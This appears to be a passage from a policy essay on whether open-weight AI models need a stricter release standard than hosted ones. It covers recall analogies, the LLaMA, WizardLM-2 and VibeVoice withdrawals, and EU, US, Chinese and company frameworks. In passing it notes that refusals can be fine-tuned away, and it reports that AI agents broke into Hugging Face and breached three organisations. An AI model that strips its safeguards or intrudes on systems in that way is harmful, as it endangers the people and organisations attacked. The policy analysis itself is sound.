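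The injunction delayed the article by about six months and drew a great deal of publicity to it. It is unclear what use anyone made of the delay. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would still have needed an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, along with rare materials and a large engineering programme. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article.

DVDs carried encryption to stop people copying films, and the method stayed secret for about three years. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS that could remove the encryption appeared online. Studios and the licensing body for the technology sued people who posted it and won court orders against some of them. Other people printed the code on T-shirts or turned it into poetry. In New York, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared its spread to an epidemic that continues after doctors have isolated the first patient. A judge banned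 the code in January 2000, three months after its release, but a California appeals court later found that it may already have spread too widely by then to count as a trade secret.

Secrecy protected the studios for three years, and the lawsuits added almost no further protection. Although the release could not be undone, it did less harm than the studios feared, since DVD sales continued to grow for several years.

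The dispute over bird flu is the closest of the three to the worry about AI and biology. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta, so it was public knowledge that such a virus was possible, but the board wanted to withhold the instructions for making it.

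Withholding the details turned out to be difficult, because some health officials needed them to watch for dangerous mutations in the wild, and nobody had a working system for sharing them only with those officials. Experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board reversed itself and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June.

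This delay of four to six months was more useful than the six-month delay in the *Progressive* case. It mainly improved decisions about later experiments. The researchers clarified what their viruses could do, the US government wrote a policy for reviewing similar research, and flu scientists paused this kind of experiment for a year. None of that produced a vaccine, and the full methods have been public since the delay ended.

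Officials were willing to reverse the usual presumption in favour of publishing only for bombs and pandemics, and even then not for long. These cases support a stricter standard for a few extreme harms much better than they support one for open weights in general. They also suggest that anyone planning a delay should arrange private access for defenders before the delay starts.

### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

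AI developers have also tried to regain control of their weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies removed from websites, but others stayed up. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained the same version to follow instructions for less than \$600.

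Meta's vetting had therefore delayed public access by a week. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to complain, but in July the company published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta evidently didn't consider the leak a reason to keep its next model closed. No catastrophe followed, but the models were weak by the standards of 2026, so this isn't reassuring about leaks of much more capable models.

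In April 2024, a Microsoft team based in Beijing published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. In a post on Hugging Face, the developers said they had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test, which Microsoft had added to its release process since their last model. They promised to finish the test quickly and publish the model again. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) describes an internal safety board that was supposed to check whether each model could do things like create violent content before approving it for release.

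404 Media reported that several people downloaded the files and posted them again in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew them. OctoAI had already begun to sell access to the larger version by then. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) still offered the smaller version more than a year later, judging by a newer model from another company advertised on the same page. Even if Microsoft had found something alarming when it ran the test, the result would not have stopped anyone with a copy from using the model.

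Staff missed a test before releasing WizardLM-2, though no one has shown that they missed a dangerous capability as a result. The case exposes a weakness in policies that rely on staff remembering a checklist. A company that publishes weights needs a control that blocks the upload until the test is complete.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates long spoken conversations from text. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code because it had found people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. It did not say what those uses were. A volunteer's page on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing software, dates the deletion of the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 September and links to backups of the code and weights.

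Detection took ten days at most, which is fast compared with many of the cases on hosted models, but it didn't end the misuse. One of the reposted copies on Hugging Face still carries Microsoft's description of its safeguards, including a hidden watermark in the audio and a log of requests for spotting abuse, though the log can't cover downloaded copies. In December Microsoft published a much smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech, so the episode made the company more selective about what it released but didn't stop it from releasing open weights.

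### Where the comparisons fail

Patients use up their pills, so the supply of a withdrawn drug soon runs out. Model weights are easily copied, so one surviving copy can restore the whole supply. An unrepaired airbag endangers the people in one car, so replacing 99% of the defective airbags prevents most of the harm. But a partial recall of weights is nearly worthless. If each of GLM-5.3's 410,074 downloads in its first days had produced one copy, and Z.ai had somehow deleted 99.9% of them, anyone holding one of the remaining 410 could start sharing the model again.

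Model weights can multiply as cane toads do, but only if a person copies them, and they need a computer to run. This gives governments and cloud companies some control over very large models, because they can restrict access to the necessary chips or close the accounts of abusive customers. The protection is weaker for small models, as LLaMA's quick arrival on laptops showed, and it shrinks as hardware improves and people find better ways to compress large models.

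Comparing open weights to publications probably makes the weights look too safe. A reader of the H5N1 papers still needs training to understand them, and the papers can't answer questions when an experiment fails. A capable model might explain the papers and answer those questions, and it can carry out some cyberattacks itself.

A hydrogen bomb design from the 1950s would still work today, while an AI model loses value as better ones appear. Few people would now choose LLaMA for anything. This limits the harm from an old model if attackers move to better models that hosts can monitor, but the danger grows if they move to a stronger open model. An old model also keeps its abilities, so one that can guide an amateur through making a virus in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2036.

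## What laws and company policies require for each form of release

The FDA judges the evidence for a new drug before anyone can sell it, and it can withdraw its approval later. Most AI rules leave it to the developer to judge the evidence before release. Where a government can order a developer to withdraw a model, the order would have the least effect on a model with open weights. Governments disagree about whether publishing a model's weights should require more evidence than hosting it, less, or the same amount.

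| Regime | Does publishing the weights change the evidence required? | Who judges the evidence? | What can anyone order afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (in force) | Less paperwork for weaker open models; the same duties for the strongest, with safeguards suited to the release plan | The developer, supervised by the European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, plus fines |
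| US federal testing before release (voluntary) | Yes, in reverse: the government asks to test only leading closed models | Government testers | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished |
| US export controls (in force) | No safety evidence required; published weights are generally exempt | Commerce Department | An end to foreign access, if a host can still end it |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | The developer | Fines |
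| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | The developer | Fines |
| China's export controls on AI models (draft of October 2026) | A licence for exporting some weights, none for hosted access | Chinese trade authorities | Little, because weights already public are exempt |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework (voluntary) | Yes: lower capability thresholds for open weights | The developer | Nothing binding |

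### The European Union

The AI Act covers general-purpose models whether people use them through an API or download them. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the documentation. This exemption doesn't lower any safety standard, because models subject only to these three requirements don't have to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

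The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are the same for open and hosted models.

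The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define open-source licences narrowly, excluding those that set extra conditions for large users. GLM-5.2 was released under the permissive MIT licence, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so it would qualify. GLM-5.3's licence probably would not, because it requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they sell access. A developer can therefore lose the exemption by adding a safety condition to its licence.

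The form of release matters more in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers who sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on the filters and bans available to a host, only on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. On a strict reading, the Code requires much more for a dangerous open model than for a dangerous hosted one, even though it has no separate threshold for open weights. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lenient developer could read the Code less strictly until the Commission objected.

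The Code also has a marginal-risk rule. Developers need not follow its measures against theft for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and they can stop guarding a model's weights once they publish them. Each strong open release can therefore end the requirement to protect several weaker closed models, including any with an ability that testers missed and that the open model lacks.

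Signing is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance another way.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure *aiming* to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. If that definition were applied to published weights, the developer might have to delete its files, stop serving the model, and ask download sites and hosting companies to do the same. These steps would not remove the copies that people already have.

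The Commission's power is therefore most useful before the weights are released. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so this warning may come during training. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the weights.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, someone who modifies an open model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest applying this to modifications that use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes on ordinary hardware, so the people who make the most worrying changes will almost never reach that threshold.

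### US federal policy

In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them. Officials would gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. NTIA warned that foreign countries could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, but it also expected open models to help the United States cooperate with allies and build relationships with developing countries.

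The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive, encouraging open-weight models and leaving developers to decide whether to publish them. In June 2026, an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between companies and the government before frontier models are released.

In August, officials told companies how the testing would work. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reported that the government would ask for early access only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that American open-weight models were exempt. A Japanese trade column, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), called this a strange distinction.

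The government tests hosted models but exempts open-weight ones, even though only hosted models can be withdrawn after release. Advocates of a stricter standard for open weights want the opposite. The exemption may have made little difference at first, because the open models that were best at hacking in August were Chinese. It would matter once an American company was ready to publish a model as capable as the closed ones under review. That company could avoid the tests by publishing the weights, though it would give up exclusive sales of the hosted model.

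An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should include open models. It says that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, and that whether to publish the weights is a separate business decision. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

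### How far export controls reach

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in a new rule released on 16 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

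When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on more general powers over emerging technologies and military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to a hosted model as an export. The department issued the order in an unpublished letter, and The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

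A similar letter would achieve little after a developer had published its weights. American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, and the developer could no longer cut off access. A letter might work before publication, but the developer could challenge it in court as a restriction on speech, as *The Progressive* did when the government tried to stop its article on the hydrogen bomb. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

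Once the weights are published, the government has to control something else. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious one. The November rule requires a licence to supply such chips to overseas data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

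That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, and retraining all of GLM-5.2 would take at least 86 H200s. The rule could hinder a company training a new frontier model or serving millions of customers, but an attacker could run or modify the largest open models with far fewer chips than the limit allows.

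An article in Just Security opposes export controls on open models themselves. It argues that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of publishing, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. It recommends that the government decide model by model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above \$500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that hosts its model. The developer judges its own evidence. The state can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for each violation but can't order the developer to withdraw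 a model.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Even this requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to weights that others had downloaded.

SB 53 also sets a baseline for marginal risk. Developers don't have to count the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a textbook or any other source except another AI model. Availability from a competitor's chatbot doesn't count, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

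New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and relies on disclosure instead. The ban might have been stricter for open-weight models, even without mentioning them, because the same capability can pose an acceptable risk behind a host's filters and an unreasonable one without them.

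Both laws rely on compute thresholds to identify dangerous models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP by 20 October 2026. The largest training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, enough for the EU's presumption of systemic risk but only a fifth of California's threshold. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to fall outside SB 53, even though it built complete exploits nearly as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

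### China's existing rules and its October draft

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. In later guidance on open-source models, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks, and specify prohibited uses. Neither the measures nor the guidance specifies what evidence a developer needs before publishing a model's weights.

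On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least $10^{26}$ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

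Press accounts differ on how the proposed controls treat models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or social stability if leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) connects the size and ranking conditions to these models, while *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists them as a separate category. The latter also gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation.

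China's proposed AI export controls would apply to some overseas deployments of restricted models but not to foreigners' use of them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would thus treat giving foreigners the weights more strictly than letting them use the hosted model. The commerce ministry says it wants to stop hostile groups from using Chinese AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

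The conditions fit the second purpose better. A large or popular model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a fairly small one may be very good at hacking. GLM-5.3, with around 750 billion parameters, would need a licence only because of its ranking. The ministry also promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. If open-weight developers get those licences without submitting test results, the draft will require no more evidence of safety than the current rules do.

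The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so it could not restrict Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule takes effect, or to design new ones just under two trillion parameters. A temporary requirement to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement, so officials will at least know what companies are sending abroad.

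### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI issued a voluntary framework in November 2026, three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The framework explicitly sets a stricter standard for open weights, but it applies only to open models near the frontier in a dangerous field, so it doesn't cover most open models.

The framework assesses a release by where people can run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first three factors determine how much risk the release creates. The fourth determines how much of that risk is tolerable, so the thresholds can rise as defences improve.

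Concordia AI and Z.ai give three reasons for setting lower capability thresholds for open weights. First, a host's filters and access checks reduce some of the risk from a hosted model. Second, a host can exclude some users, while publication makes the model available to everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded groups. Third, an attacker can fine-tune an open model, so people may get more from it than its score at release indicates.

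Suppose harm becomes unacceptable when attackers can get 60 points of help on some scale. A hosted model scores 70 without safeguards, but its host's controls limit users to 50 points of help. An open model scores 50 as released, but an attacker could fine-tune it to reach 65. The developer can host the first model but shouldn't publish the second, even though the second is less capable.

However, a developer could count the same danger twice. If it has fine-tuned the model toward misuse and measured a score of 65, it should compare that score with the limit of 60, without also lowering the limit to allow for the same fine-tuning. A further margin makes sense only for what the developer couldn't test, such as training methods not yet invented. The framework doesn't specify how large that margin should be. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored between a few points and thirty points higher than GLM-5.2 on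 hacking tests, which suggests that the margin could be anywhere in that range.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- *Green.* The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have fine-tuned or stripped of their refusals. The developer can publish the weights.
- *Yellow.* The risk is tolerable only with safeguards. The developer can stage the release, restrict access to vetted users, or host the model while it evaluates the weights.
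- *Red.* The risk is unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones release until it has reassessed the model.

Concordia AI and Z.ai admit that a developer can't reverse the release of an open model that it later moves into the red zone. The developer has to rely on download sites, hosting companies and others to limit the damage, who could remove public copies, check customers' identities and share warnings about new kinds of misuse. A red rating can mean stopping access to a hosted model, but for an open model that is already public, it is mostly a warning to others.

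The yellow zone is also unclear, because a staged release can end in full publication. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't specify which zone the model was in when Z.ai published its weights. If it was green, Z.ai must have judged the risk acceptable even from versions without safeguards, but if it was yellow, publishing the weights removed most of the controls that made the risk tolerable. A developer that uses these zones should state which zone a model is in when it publishes the weights, and explain why.

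Under the framework, developers should also test again after a material change in training methods or in how the model uses tools, and regularly check whether many small releases have added up to a large risk. Models more capable than the best closed models would need outside audits. But Concordia AI and Z.ai leave the final decision to the developer, even though it may have promised customers a release date for the weights.

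### What the companies' own frameworks do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the same "High" threshold for hosted and open models, but crossing it has different consequences. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and launched it in July 2025 with extra safeguards. OpenAI sought stronger evidence before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Because users could remove any safeguards, it tested whether versions trained toward misuse would reach High.

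Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy makes protecting weights from theft one of the main safeguards for its more dangerous models. Publishing those weights would defeat that safeguard, so the policy implies a stricter rule for open release even without a separate capability threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger protection for weights as a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities, because someone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models. If a Gemma model reached one of those capabilities, publishing its weights would be hard to reconcile with this recommendation. The framework's 2025 version defines the capabilities without regard to how Google plans to release the model.

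Meta addresses the form of release most directly. In its 2025 framework, it promised to check whether risks would stay within limits under the planned method of release, and ruled out releasing models at its "high" risk level until safeguards had reduced the risk. The newsletter post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a later verdict, apparently Meta's own, that a model had reached the high-risk threshold before mitigation and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The developer judged hosting the model and publishing it differently.

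Such promises are hard to check. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one. They also warned that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly, so a strict company policy protects the public only until a less strict company builds a similarly capable model.

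### One trigger for all models, or a stricter bar for open weights

Amodei and the Tech Policy Press article favour the same testing requirements for all sufficiently capable models. Concordia AI and Z.ai, like Özcan and colleagues, want stronger evidence of safety before a model is released openly, an approach that prevents different errors.

A single trigger for open and hosted models is simpler, and it keeps dangerous hosted models under scrutiny. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations, although nobody had published their weights. A single trigger also leaves less room for arguments over borderline cases, such as a download that is technically restricted but available to anyone who ticks a box. Closed developers also can't use it to burden only their open competitors.

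A single pass mark for both forms of release may be too lenient for publishing or too strict for hosting. In the earlier slow-harm example, the tolerable probability of danger was 4.8% for hosting and 0.1% for publishing. For a model with a 1% probability of danger, a single pass mark of 4.8% would allow both releases, and a single mark of 0.1% would block both. Separate marks would allow hosting and block publishing.

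If a regulator had to choose one threshold for many such models, the lenient one would do better only if developers hosted more than 11 models for each one they published, because hosting a model gained about 0.8 and publishing one lost about 9. When harm comes fast, the two thresholds are nearly the same, so using separate ones would change very few decisions.

Regulators will also make mistakes under either design, and they can reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken permission to publish. This favours a stricter standard for open weights, unless delaying release would do lasting damage to defenders or competition.

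A stricter standard, however, needs a more impartial judge, since hosts and open-weight developers both have money at stake, and it must specify what result would permit publication. A national rule also binds only the developers that the country can reach. If Europe stopped one company from publishing a model and a company elsewhere published an equivalent, attackers in Europe could download the equivalent.

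The two designs can be combined because they concern different decisions. A regulator could use one capability trigger to decide which models need serious testing, then require stronger results before a developer publishes the weights. The EU's Code comes closest to this, though it lets the developer decide how much stronger the results must be. The trigger would have to depend on measured abilities as well as computing power, or a model like GLM-5.3 might never face the stricter requirement for publishing weights.

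Commey proposes that a release review also estimate how long each group would wait for a substitute, how much capability publishing the model would add, and how many people could use the model only if it were public. For a staged release, reviewers would ask how quickly the chosen defenders could put protections in place. Laws in the EU, California and New York don't require these estimates, so a developer can comply with all three without saying whom its decision would help or delay.
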